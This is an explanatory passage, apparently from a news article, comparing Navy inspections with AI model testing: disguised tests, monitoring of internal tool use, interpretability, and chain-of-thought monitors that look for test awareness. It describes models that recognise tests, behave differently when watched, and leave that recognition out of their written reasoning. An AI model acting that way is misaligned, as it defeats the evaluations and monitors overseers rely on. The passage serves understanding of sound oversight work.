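AI developers have advantages over Navy inspectors. They can run hundreds of tests quickly, start each from the same version of the model and disguise tests as ordinary work. They can also study real use, and OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model operates tools. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, will analyse the internal workings of models, while Navy inspectors have no comparable way to examine a sailor's thinking.

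The Navy has one advantage over people who test AI systems, because crews get tired of performing for observers. A model that reliably recognises tests might behave as well in the thousandth test as in the first.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can check it for signs that a model thinks it is being tested. This gives only a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without writing so. If automated graders penalise a model during training for writing that it is being tested, it may also learn to leave this out and still behave differently in tests. OpenAI therefore recommends in its guidelines that these graders not see the model's reasoning.
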